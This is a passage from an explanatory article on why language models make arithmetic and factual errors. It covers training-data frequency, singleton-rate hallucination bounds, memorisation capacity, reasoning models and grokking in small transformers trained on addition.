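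*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reported that performance on six of the contest's eleven tasks recovered in still larger models. Adding one solved example to the prompt stopped or reversed the decline on all eleven. When Wu and Xiao repeated the Redefine questions in 2026, GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning in 99.8% of cases and GPT-5.6-terra in 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in only 63.0%. Without the redefinition, the two GPT models used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time, so their answers depended on the context.

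### When the mistakes are the model's own

An early mistake in a model's own answer can affect later predictions in the same way as a mistake in the prompt. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with a running total in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with values from −99 to 99, then gave them a word at each turn and had them add its value to the total. They also replaced the record of earlier turns with one containing a chosen share of wrong totals.

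A turn counted as correct if the model added the new value properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier error did not by itself make later turns count as wrong. Still, the more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models lost some accuracy even with a perfect record because the text had become long. Larger models were less affected by length but no less affected by errors. Errors did not affect models trained to write long working before answering. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of the preceding text.

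Something similar may happen within a single number. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the operands, so 592 × 392 must end in 4 because 2 × 2 = 4. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, measured the probability models gave to the correct last digit. For products of two five-digit numbers, Llama 2 13B gave it an average probability of 0.13 after writing the earlier digits itself, often wrongly. When the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits, the average rose to 0.43. For Mistral 7B it rose from 0.22 to 0.55.

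The earlier digits are irrelevant to the calculation, but they are good evidence about whether the writer can multiply. Gambardella and colleagues propose that the network's internal state reflects that the answer so far is wrong, and that the model then continues it as a wrong answer. They haven't shown this conclusively, because they averaged over only ten problems of each size and did not deliberately insert wrong digits. On 592 × 392, the Llama models most often produced a marker that ended the answer instead of the last digit, so some of the difference may come from uncertainty about how long the number should be.

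### Why birthdays are harder than sums

A model can also be wrong because the text contains too little information, even if every statement in it is true. Kalai and colleagues prove this for arbitrary facts, meaning questions whose correct answers are independent random draws. For any training method, with a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;s-\delta-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}$$

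Here *N* is the number of training examples, and *s*, the singleton rate, is the number of questions answered exactly once in those examples, divided by *N*. The term *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The term δ measures miscalibration and tends to be small after training with cross-entropy. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the bound is about 18% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is hardly above the singleton rate, so the bound can't be much higher.

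The singleton rate, the share of a sample made up of things seen exactly once, is roughly the probability that the next observation will be new, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. In the earlier example, where 20% of the birthdays occur once, about 20% of later questions will concern people whose birthdays are not in the text, and a guess is right one time in 365. The model could avoid the error by writing "I don't know", but if such replies are rare in the text, a calibrated model seldom writes them. According to *Innovation* (2026), calibrated models therefore hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible falsehoods, at roughly the rate at which facts are missing from the training text.

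The bound does not apply to sums because their answers are not independent. There are a million ways to add two numbers between 0 and 999, but the hundred single-digit sums and the rule for carrying determine every answer. So even if almost every long sum in a text appeared only once, that would not imply a minimum error rate.

But a model can use a pattern in its data only if it is able to learn that pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the example of older models that predicted each word from the previous two. After "was completely out of", such a model can't use an earlier pronoun to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". It couldn't add either, because "7 + 5 =" and "8 + 5 =" end in the same two tokens. Kalai and colleagues put a DeepSeek-V3 failure in the same category. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the model answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the related model R1 spelled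 the word out and counted one. GPT-3 also seems to have gotten its product wrong because it had not learned the rule.

### What post-training corrects and what it leaves

Post-training can make a true answer more likely than a popular false one, because it doesn't have to match how often each appears in the text. Kalai and colleagues note that it reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, base models scored well below chat models with similar scores on general tests, which also suggests that post-training made models more truthful. But post-training doesn't always weaken tendencies learned in pretraining. In another of the contest's tasks, models had to repeat a sentence containing an error, such as a typo. Larger models tended to correct the error, and McKenzie and colleagues found this tendency stronger in some post-trained models,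 even though developers had trained them to follow instructions.

Post-training can do much less about facts that a model never learned. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) reports that a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion weights gave truthful answers to 70% of the questions in TruthfulQA but correct answers to only 4% of those in SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. The gap is partly due to scoring, since saying "I don't know" counts as truthful in TruthfulQA but as a failure in SimpleQA.

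Missing context also remains a problem. Some of Wu and Xiao's questions use familiar words with special definitions. Without those definitions, GPT-6-astra got 36.5% of these questions wrong, compared with 4.2% for words with their usual meanings. Supplying the definitions raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy on the whole set from 70% to 97%, while asking the model to explain each term from its own knowledge raised it only to 71%. Arithmetic depends on context in the same way. On a page that uses base 8, where digits run only from 0 to 7, the correct continuation of "7 + 5 =" is 14.

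Post-training may even encourage guessing. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that developers tune for high scores does better by always answering, even when it has only a 10% chance of getting a long sum right. The researchers propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer would lose nine points and a correct answer would earn one.

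## How much arithmetic the training text holds, and how accuracy follows it

A large collection of web text almost certainly contains enough copies of 7 + 5 for 12 to be the most common continuation. This soon stops being true for longer numbers, because the number of possible sums grows much faster than the amount of text.

### How many sums fit in a corpus

There are 90 two-digit numbers, from 10 to 99, so there are 90 × 90 = 8,100 ordered pairs of them. For numbers with *n* digits, the count is

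$$(9\times 10^{\,n-1})^2 = 81\times 10^{\,2n-2}$$

Each extra digit therefore multiplies the number of pairs by 100. A sum written as "48 + 76 = 124", followed by a line break, takes 3*n* + 7 characters. It takes one more if the answer has more digits than the operands, which happens about 60% of the time. The table gives the size of a file that lists every such sum once.

| Digits in each operand | Ordered pairs | Size of the full list |
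|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,100 | 110 kilobytes |
| 3 | 810,000 | 13 megabytes |
| 4 | 81 million | 1.6 gigabytes |
| 5 | 8.1 billion | 183 gigabytes |
| 6 | 810 billion | 21 terabytes |
| 7 | 81 trillion | 2,300 terabytes |

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, built a search index for several corpora, or bodies of text, of the kind developers use for pretraining. The Pile, an older public corpus, has 1.3 terabytes of text, and the newer DCLM-baseline has 17. They estimate that all of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which most such corpora come, has about 1,000 terabytes. The list of three-digit sums would take up 1/100,000 of the Pile, and the five-digit list about a seventh of it. The six-digit list is larger than DCLM-baseline. The seven-digit list is more than twice the size of Common Crawl, so no model can have read all the seven-digit sums, or even a large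 share of them.

The training text has plenty of room for every sum of two- and three-digit numbers, so coverage depends on which sums people write. They write 200 + 150 far more often than 487 + 356. The base-rate argument is also weak for a sum that appears only once, because an error in that copy makes the wrong answer the most common one.

Most published counts are of single numbers or test questions, not complete sums. For example, *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) used the infini-gram index to count numbers in Dolma, a corpus of 3 trillion tokens. It counted only numbers with a space on each side, because a plain search for 50 would also find 1,500.

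The first premise of the base-rate argument should be easy to check for 7 + 5. The index that Xu and colleagues built counts a string of up to ten characters in under 0.4 seconds, and "7 + 5 = 12" has ten. The counts would need careful interpretation, because a search for the mistake "7 + 5 = 11" also finds the correct sum "107 + 5 = 112", and a search for "7 + 5 = 12" misses "7+5=12" and "seven plus five is twelve".

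### GPT-3's scores and the search for its test questions

In 2020, Brown and colleagues made the best-known attempt to find a model's test sums in its training text. They gave GPT-3 ten arithmetic tests, each with 2,000 random problems such as "What is 48 plus 76?". They drew both operands from 0 to 99 for the two-digit test, from 0 to 999 for the three-digit test, and so on, so some had fewer digits. Only an exact answer counted. With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got these scores:

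| Maximum digits | Possible pairs | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 100% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 1 million | 80.2% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 100 million | 25–26% | 25–26% |
| 5 | 10 billion | 9–10% | 9–10% |

These are direct answers from an old base model, so they are weak evidence of how well current models add. They are still useful here because Brown and colleagues also had the training text.

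Accuracy falls as sums get longer. The base-rate argument predicts this, because the training text must contain a smaller share of the possible longer sums, but so does imperfect calculation, because longer sums have more columns and carries. GPT-3's other scores show that having few possible problems was not enough for high accuracy. It got only 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right, though they use the same 10,000 pairs as two-digit addition. It got 21.3% on problems such as 6 + (4 × 8), which combine three single-digit numbers and have only 9,000 possible forms. The base-rate argument could still explain the multiplication score if people write down fewer two-digit products than sums, which is probably true.

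Accuracy also depended heavily on the prompt. On four-digit addition, GPT-3 scored 4.0% with only an instruction, 14.0% with one solved example and 25.5% with many. The training text was the same in all three cases, so at least some of the failures without examples must have had a cause other than poor coverage, such as not recognising what kind of answer the question required.

To check for memorisation, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit addition problems, written either with plus and equals signs or with the word "plus". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and, in a similar search, 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. If the rate for additions holds for all million possible ones, the text contained about 8,500 of them in these forms, or between 5,000 and 14,000 allowing for chance.

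GPT-3 got about 1,604 of the 2,000 additions right. Even if it had memorized all 17 that the search found in the training text, it answered nearly 1,590 others correctly. Memorization explains the subtractions even less well, because GPT-3 scored higher on them than on the additions, although the search found only an eighth as many. GPT-3 scored 9–10% on five-digit addition, which implies that it could solve about a billion different sums. Listing each of these once would take more than 20 gigabytes.

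The search missed some text from which a model can learn addition. A sentence about a theatre with 350 seats, 200 in the stalls and 150 in the balcony, teaches a model something about 200 + 150 without a plus sign or an equals sign. Invoices, league tables and nutrition labels do the same. The true coverage was therefore higher than 0.85%, perhaps much higher for round numbers, but it is very unlikely to have been near 80% for random three-digit pairs. Prose also can't plausibly supply a billion five-digit sums.

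### What a missed carry shows

Brown and colleagues also noted that when GPT-3 was wrong, it had often failed to carry a 1. They took this as a sign that it was attempting the calculation rather than looking up a table. Someone who misremembers an answer has no particular reason to be off by exactly one carry.

But the same mistake could come from a much smaller memorised table, one that holds only the hundred single-digit sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. A system that applied these sums to each column separately would miss every carry. For 47 + 35, it would get 12 in the right-hand column and 7 in the left, and write 72.

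A system that ignored carries between columns would get 55% of two-digit sums right, because 55 of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to nine or less and only a carry from the right-hand column would cause an error. In a three-digit sum two columns must avoid a carry, so it would get about 30% right (0.55 × 0.55). GPT-3 scored 100% on two-digit sums and 80% on three-digit sums, so it got most of the carries right. Those carries are better evidence of calculation than the ones it missed.

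The scores are consistent with GPT-3 having memorized some common sums and worked out others from patterns learned from similar sums. They do not show whether those patterns were equally reliable for all numbers.

### Accuracy and the frequency of numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* by counting numbers instead of complete sums. They used GPT-J-6B, a base model with 6 billion weights from the research group EleutherAI, and two smaller EleutherAI models. EleutherAI had published both the models and their training text, the Pile, so the researchers could count how often each number occurred in the text and how often two numbers occurred within five words of each other. They call these counts term frequencies.

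The first operand was a number below 100 and the second a number from 1 to 50, which gave 5,000 problems for each operation. Even the "rare" operands occurred in the Pile on the order of a million times or more. The prompts contained 0 to 16 solved examples, and the researchers averaged the results over five random choices of examples.

Their main measure is the performance gap. They rank the numbers by term frequency and subtract the accuracy on the bottom tenth from the accuracy on the top tenth:

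$$\Delta = \text{Acc}(\text{most frequent tenth}) - \text{Acc}(\text{least frequent tenth})$$

The table shows GPT-J's accuracy and two versions of the gap. One ranks problems by how often the first operand occurs, and the other by how often it occurs near the correct answer.

| Operation | Solved examples | Accuracy | Gap, first operand | Gap, operand and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0 | 5.4% | 18.0 | 30.8 |
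| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 | 89.9 |
| Multiplication | 8 | 42.9% | 74.6 | 86.0 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9% | 73.3 | 82.6 |
| Addition | 0 | 1.6% | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| Addition | 8 | 89.6% | 16.3 | 29.6 |
| Addition | 16 | 88.6% | 16.4 | 31.0 |

The 77.6-point gap in multiplication means that GPT-J got at least 77.6% of the products right when the first operand was among the most frequent, and at most 22.4% when it was among the least frequent. In addition, GPT-J still got between 71% and 83% right on the least frequent operands, assuming it did at least as well as its average on the most frequent ones. Frequency therefore made a much larger difference in multiplication than in addition.

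Razeghi and colleagues found similar gaps on harder versions of the task. When they replaced the plus sign with "#", so that the model had to work out the operation from 16 examples, accuracy on the same sums was only 26.2%, with a gap of 38.5 points. They also tested conversions between units of time. With eight examples, GPT-J correctly converted years to months, which means multiplying by 12, 45.4% of the time. The gap was 55 points when they ranked the problems by how often the number occurred near the word "year".

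Converting decades to years was the exception. With two examples, GPT-J scored 76.5%, with a gap of 38.8 points between frequent and rare numbers. With eight, it scored 99.6% and the gap was zero. The conversion only requires adding a 0 to the end of the number, and GPT-J seems to have applied this rule to frequent and rare numbers alike. But a near-perfect score leaves little room for a gap, so a zero gap on a very easy task is weaker evidence that frequency doesn't matter.

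Razeghi and colleagues argue that searching the training text for GPT-3's test questions was the wrong kind of check, because a model may be more reliable on a sum it has never read if the sum's numbers are common in that text. They conclude that claims about reasoning should come with evidence that accuracy does not depend on how often the numbers appear. They add that even equal accuracy on common and rare numbers would not prove reasoning.

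### Whether frequent numbers are simply easier

Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim, and caution is warranted because frequent numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes their products easier to calculate. The ten most frequent first operands are probably mostly single digits and 10, while the ten least frequent are probably numbers such as 67, 83 and 97.

This alone could produce a gap as large as GPT-J's. Suppose a pupil multiplies correctly only when at least one operand is easy, meaning a single digit or a multiple of ten. Of the first operands from 0 to 99, 19 are easy, as are 14 of the second operands from 1 to 50. Both operands are hard with a probability of 0.81 × 0.72, or about 58%, so the pupil gets about 42% of the products right.

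If the most frequent tenth of first operands are all easy and the least frequent tenth are all hard, the pupil gets every product right in the top tenth, but only the 28% with an easy second operand in the bottom tenth. The gap is 72 points, and overall accuracy is 42%. GPT-J with eight examples had a gap of 74.6 points and an accuracy of 42.9%. The close match is partly luck, but the example shows that a gap this large can appear even when the frequency of numbers in text has no influence.

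The accuracy gaps are larger when problems are ranked by how often an operand and the answer occur together, but these gaps don't show that frequency itself raises accuracy either. A small answer requires small operands, so this ranking also sorts problems by difficulty, and does so more thoroughly than ranking by the operand alone.

GPT-J's accuracy was more than 20 points higher when the first operand was 24 than when it was 23. For example, it correctly answered 432 for 24 × 18, but answered 462 instead of 414 for 23 × 18. The two operands are too close in size for size to explain the gap, but they differ in divisibility as well as frequency, since 24 is divisible by 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12, and 23 is prime. People use 24 so often partly because it divides conveniently, as in the hours of a day, and its divisibility may also make it easier for a model to multiply. A better test would compare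 numbers that match in size and divisibility but differ in frequency, or train models on texts that differ only in how often certain numbers occur.

If frequency does have an effect of its own, memorised answers are only one possible mechanism. Training also adjusts a rarer number's embedding less often, which could make the embedding less precise. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) found that the precision of these embeddings explains a large part of models' errors in elementary arithmetic, and that adjusting them to fit a regular pattern reduced the errors. But it also found that the embeddings in a range of open models were nearly perfect. Numbers that occur millions of times should have precise embeddings, so imprecision probably doesn't explain most of GPT-J's gap.

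Frequent numbers don't always help. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* tested models on situations such as drawing a marble from 50 blue and 84 red ones, where a calibrated model should predict the two colours in that proportion. When one number was much more common in text than the other, base models did this worse, while models with further training to follow instructions did it better.

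### When the model favours common answers

Counting is a cleaner test than multiplication because a list of 30 items is no easier to count than a list of 29. McCoy and colleagues asked the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to count the letters or words in lists of 1 to 100 items. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time for lists of 30 letters but 17% of the time for lists of 29, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). In an example from McCoy and colleagues, it answered 30 for both lengths.

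They had predicted such a result from Bayes' rule. A language model looks for the output with the highest probability given the input, and by Bayes' rule this is the output that maximises

$$P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\;P(\text{output})$$

The first factor, the likelihood, measures how well the input fits a possible answer. The second, the prior, is how common that answer is in text, whatever the question. It differs from the base rate, which is how often 12 follows "7 + 5 =".

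The prior can affect a network's answer even in a task with one correct answer because, as McCoy and colleagues point out, a network never learns the likelihood perfectly. Several answers keep some probability, and the more common ones have an advantage. If the network had learned the likelihood perfectly, every wrong answer would have a likelihood of zero, and multiplying that by a large prior would still give zero.

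For example, suppose a model can judge the length of a list only roughly. The true length has a likelihood of 0.5, and the numbers just below and above it have 0.25 each. Suppose also that 30 is four times as common in text as 28, 29 or 31. These figures are invented.

| True length | Probability of one too few | Probability of the true length | Probability of one too many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 14% | 29% | 57% |
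| 30 | 10% | 80% | 10% |

This model always answers 30 under greedy decoding, so it is right for every list of 30 and wrong for every list of 29, even though its likelihoods are equally accurate for both lengths. If the likelihood were 0.98 for the true length and 0.01 for each neighbouring length, the probability of 29 for a list of 29 would rise to 95%, and the prior would have little effect.

The formula is consistent with a model that calculates imperfectly and also favours common answers. A preference for common answers does not show that the model is only reciting, since it may have calculated an approximate answer first. McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to describe the problem a model is trained to solve, and to predict how a system that solves it approximately will behave. They do not claim that a network computes the two factors.

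They also separated frequency from size. Across all the list lengths, accuracy followed a number's frequency in C4, a corpus of web text, more closely than its size. For GPT-4 counting words, the rank correlation in absolute value was 0.84 with frequency and 0.70 with size. They then picked numbers that were at least twice as common as their close neighbours and compared each with the two numbers below it and the two above, so the average size was the same in both groups. The models were still much more accurate on the common numbers.

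### Common and rare versions of the same calculation

How often a whole task appears in the training text can also affect accuracy. McCoy and colleagues asked the models to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and to multiply a number by 7/5 and add 31, which has no special use. GPT-4 got 33% of the first kind right and none of the second. For 328, it correctly gave 622.4 on the first task, but gave 457.6 instead of 490.2 on the second.

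The two formulas require the same steps, so difficulty is a much less likely explanation here than in the multiplication tests. But the formulas give different outputs for the same inputs, and the temperature formula might have produced more common numbers, so the researchers repeated the test with matching outputs. In that test, GPT-3.5 scored 60% on the temperature formula and 1% on the other, and GPT-4 scored 44% and 0%.

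Text for international readers often gives temperatures in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, so a model could have learned many pairs of values without learning the conversion formula. Or it could have seen enough examples to learn the formula and apply it to some new numbers. The test doesn't show which happened, but in either case success depended on the task being common.

The clearest result comes from a cipher that works much like addition, replacing each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet and starting again at A after Z. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% with a shift of 13 and less than 3% with all the others. Difficulty can't explain this pattern, because a shift of 2 can't be harder than both 1 and 3. The shifts GPT-4 handled well are the three most common in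 C4. A shift of 1 is the natural example for explaining the cipher, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

Alphabetical order appears in C4 about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse. Ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order. Reversing the order therefore made little difference when both versions were common.

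McCoy and colleagues asked for direct answers in most of these tests. They claim only that rare tasks are harder for language models, not impossible.

### What happened with reasoning models

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests on an early version of o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before answering. Users could not read this reasoning, but OpenAI reported how many tokens it contained.

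The effect of rare tasks mostly disappeared with o1, which scored about the same on the common and rare versions of all five pairs of tasks. One pair was the two linear formulas, which were the closest to ordinary arithmetic of the tests repeated with o1. GPT-4 had shown a large difference between these formulas. o1 also used almost the same number of tokens for both, so the rare formula doesn't seem to have required more work.

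Differences can be hard to detect when scores are near 100%, so the researchers made two of the other tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with the letter *i*, o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. When the encoded messages were less predictable, it decoded those shifted by 13 letters more reliably than those shifted by 12. It scored 100% on acronyms made from the first letters of words and 99.9% on the rarer kind made from the second letters, but the rarer kind took far more tokens.

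The preference for likely answers was more persistent. In the cipher test, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% when the hidden message was an improbable string of words to 92% when it was an ordinary sentence. o1 also tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons. The model predicts its working token by token, so the working may drift towards likely wording. The model may also compare several lines of reasoning and prefer one that leads to a more plausible answer.

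Later studies of related effects in other models have had mixed results. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models with questions about sentences that nest one clause inside another and describe either plausible or implausible events. On the hardest questions about very complex sentences, turning on Claude's reasoning raised its accuracy from 18.0% to 58.8% for plausible sentences and from 15.6% to 60.8% for implausible ones, which removed its small advantage on plausible sentences. Reasoning also made Gemini and DeepSeek much more accurate, but they gained more on the plausible sentences, so it did not make them less dependent on plausibility.

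In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked models how often one character occurred in a paragraph of at least 150 words, with five attempts at each question. OpenAI's o1 was right every time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning, succeeded on 25% of the questions, and DeepSeek-R1, which does reason, on none. When o1 had to count three or more different words in much longer paragraphs, its success rate fell below 40%. Part of this decline occurs because every additional word to check is another chance to make a mistake, which is unrelated to how often numbers appear in the training text.

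The same researchers also showed that familiar text can cause errors. They took 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words or numbers to make each one trivial. One puzzle starts with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour, and the question is whether all of them can end up the same colour. They can't. In the trivial version, there are 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and they all end up maroon. Models did well on the original puzzles but often failed on the trivial versions, sometimes by repeating reasoning that suited only the original.

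Malek and colleagues then rewrote 64 of the trivial puzzles with the same logic but a new setting, such as football fans who change teams. Every model did better on these. Evidently, the models could do the easy calculation, but the resemblance to a famous puzzle had interfered. This is stronger evidence than a correlation with word counts, because only the familiarity of the text changed.

Recent evidence of this quality is harder to find for ordinary arithmetic. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) lists the distribution of the pretraining data as one of four main causes of numerical errors, along with tokenization, the way models represent positions in a text, and the embeddings of numbers. Common and rare numbers can differ in several of these respects at once.

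*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) nearly repeats the work on term frequencies, but uses models that write out their working. It makes the numbers in mathematical problems rarer by adding digits or turning whole numbers into decimals. These changes also lengthen the calculation, so a fall in accuracy could come from rarity, length or both.

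## How a model learns to answer sums it has never read

GPT-3 correctly answered nearly 1,590 three-digit additions that a search did not find in its training text. The base-rate argument can't explain these answers. The loss doesn't explain them either, because it is computed only on contexts that occur in the text. A network that memorizes every sum in its training text and one that learns to add can have the same loss on that text but answer a new sum differently.

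### The cost of a list and the cost of a rule

Storing an answer takes up room in a model's weights. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity by training models on random sequences, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can only memorise them. GPT-type models held about 3.6 bits per weight. Adding two numbers of up to three digits can give 1,999 different answers, so storing one answer takes log₂ 1999, or about 11 bits. Multiplying those 11 bits by the number of operand pairs and dividing by 3.6 gives the number of weights needed to store every answer.

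| Maximum digits | Bits per answer | Weights for the complete list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 118 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 21,000 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 3 million |
| 4 | 14.3 | 400 million |
| 5 | 17.6 | 49 billion |
| 6 | 20.9 | 5.8 trillion |

A rule for adding column by column needs only 200 entries, two for each pair of digits, with and without an incoming carry. It also needs some way to line up the columns and pass on the carries. The capacity this takes is harder to estimate, but it doesn't multiply by 100 with every extra digit.

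A large model has enough room to memorize short sums, so a lack of space alone can't explain why it would learn a rule for them. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, and a list of every sum of up to four digits would have filled less than 1% of them. But the same weights also have to hold what the model learns from the rest of its training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can hold about 3.6 gigabytes, and Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes.

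Training also adjusts a rule far more often than an entry in a stored list. Suppose a text contains 10,000 random three-digit sums. Almost every sum occurs only once, so training adjusts its list entry once. But each of the hundred possible pairs of final digits occurs about 100 times. Each sum whose operands end in 7 and 5 can shift the weights in a way that helps with other such sums, and these shifts add up.

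Many developers also use weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that this penalty can favour learning a rule over memorising. A network that already gives the right answers can lower its cross-entropy further by raising their scores, but this usually requires larger weights. A circuit (the part of a network that carries out a particular task) therefore has an advantage if it produces high scores from small weights, which Varma and colleagues call efficiency. A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows because it has to change for nearly every new example, while a general circuit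 already handles the new examples. They infer that there is a critical number of examples above which the general circuit is more efficient.

They add that when there are few possible inputs, even the complete set may be smaller than this number. That could well be true of the hundred single-digit sums. A model might memorize 7 + 5 = 12 and still need a rule to use it in 47 + 35.

### Small models trained only on addition

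In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee et al. (2023) trained a transformer with 10.6 million weights on only sums. Transformers are the type of network behind nearly all current language models. This one started from random weights and learned only to predict the next character. The researchers then tested it on sums that were not in its training set, using numbers of up to three digits.

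One version of the training data reversed the digits of each answer, so that 128 + 367 was followed by 594 instead of 495. The network could not add after training on 1,000 of these examples, but it added perfectly after training on 4,000, or 0.4% of the million possible pairs. With answers in the usual order, accuracy levelled off slightly above 85%, even with 10,000 examples. The usual order is harder because the leftmost digit, which the network must write first, can depend on every digit of both operands, whereas a network that starts from the right needs only two digits and a carry at each step. Ordinary text has answers in the usual order, so language models have to learn the harder version.

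Lee and colleagues explain the sudden rise by comparing it to filling in a table with most of its entries missing. In an addition table, each entry is a number for its row plus a number for its column:

$$M = N\mathbf{1}^{T} + \mathbf{1}N^{T}$$

*N* is the column of numbers to be added, and **1** is a column of ones. Each of the two terms has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. The table therefore has rank two, however large it is, and a few entries determine the rest. Someone who knows that the table has this form can work out any corner of a rectangle from the other three. For example, 4 + 2 = 6, 4 + 5 = 9 and 7 + 2 = 9 together imply that 7 + 5 is 9 + 9 − 6 = 12. Each gap filled this way can help to fill others, so success comes suddenly once enough entries are known.

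For two-digit addition, the network and a standard table-filling algorithm both became almost perfect when given about 1,500 of the table's 10,000 entries. But they can't have been working in the same way, because the algorithm can't fill in a row that has no entries. When Lee and colleagues withheld 500 of the 1,000 possible operands, the network trained on reversed answers still got every sum containing them right. It read numbers one digit at a time, so even a withheld number was made of familiar digits. A model with a single token for each three-digit number would have an untrained embedding for each withheld number, and might do much worse.

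Withholding a digit reduced accuracy more. When the digit 5 never appeared in the ones column during training, the network with reversed answers got 66% of sums with a 5 there right, compared with 94% when 5 was withheld from the tens column and 85% for the hundreds. The network evidently transferred some of what it had learned about 5 from the other columns. The transfer would have been complete if it had learned the schoolbook rule, which treats all columns alike. It also did poorly on numbers whose length was missing from its training set.

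### Memorising first and generalising later

A network can also memorise its examples and learn the rule later. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113. The network was trained on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes over the training set, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

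The change inside the network was gradual. The finished network computed its answers from five periodic patterns, so Nanda and colleagues removed these patterns from the outputs of earlier versions to measure how much each relied on them. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised its training pairs without using the patterns. From then until epoch 9,400, a general circuit gradually replaced the memorised answers. During this phase, removing the patterns harmed performance more and more, although the loss on seen and unseen pairs hardly changed when they were left in. The loss on unseen pairs dropped suddenly only in the last phase, up to about epoch 14,000, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution. In a simplified simulation by Varma and colleagues, the memorising circuit gives confident wrong answers to new inputs, which would explain why the general circuit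 took so long to reduce the loss on unseen pairs.

Varma and colleagues predicted two further effects and then observed both. When they took a network that had grokked and trained it further on a much smaller set of examples, it went back to memorising and failed on new inputs again. When the number of examples was close to the critical number, a network's accuracy on new inputs made a delayed jump, but only to 83%. These results are strong evidence that the amount of training data helps determine whether a network memorises or generalises. Weight decay also matters, since Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without it or a similar penalty.

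Memorising first is not a necessary stage. With enough data, Nanda and colleagues found, the loss on seen and unseen pairs fell together. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers of many sizes on division modulo a prime number. Small models generalised without delay, even when they had room to memorise the whole training set, while larger ones memorised it first. Song and Ye attribute this to speed. They measured how many epochs models needed to memorise random answers, and found that the time depended on *f*, the fraction of a model's capacity that the list would fill:

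$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.1\,e^{11.1 f}$$

A model that needs half its capacity to store the list takes about 3,100 epochs to memorise it, while one that needs a tenth takes about 37. Larger models therefore tend to memorise the list before they can learn the rule. The same fits predicted that no model size would grok consistently for primes above about 168, which come with more training data. For the primes 197 and 199, none of the sizes tested grokked in all ten runs.

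Morris and colleagues describe a different sequence for ordinary text, in which models memorise until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalise. The two findings need not conflict, because text is full of names and dates that no rule predicts. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that grokking does occur outside algorithmic tasks. But it usually occurs when a model makes thousands of passes over a small set of examples. Pretraining is very different, so a language model may well learn to add without the delay seen in grokking.

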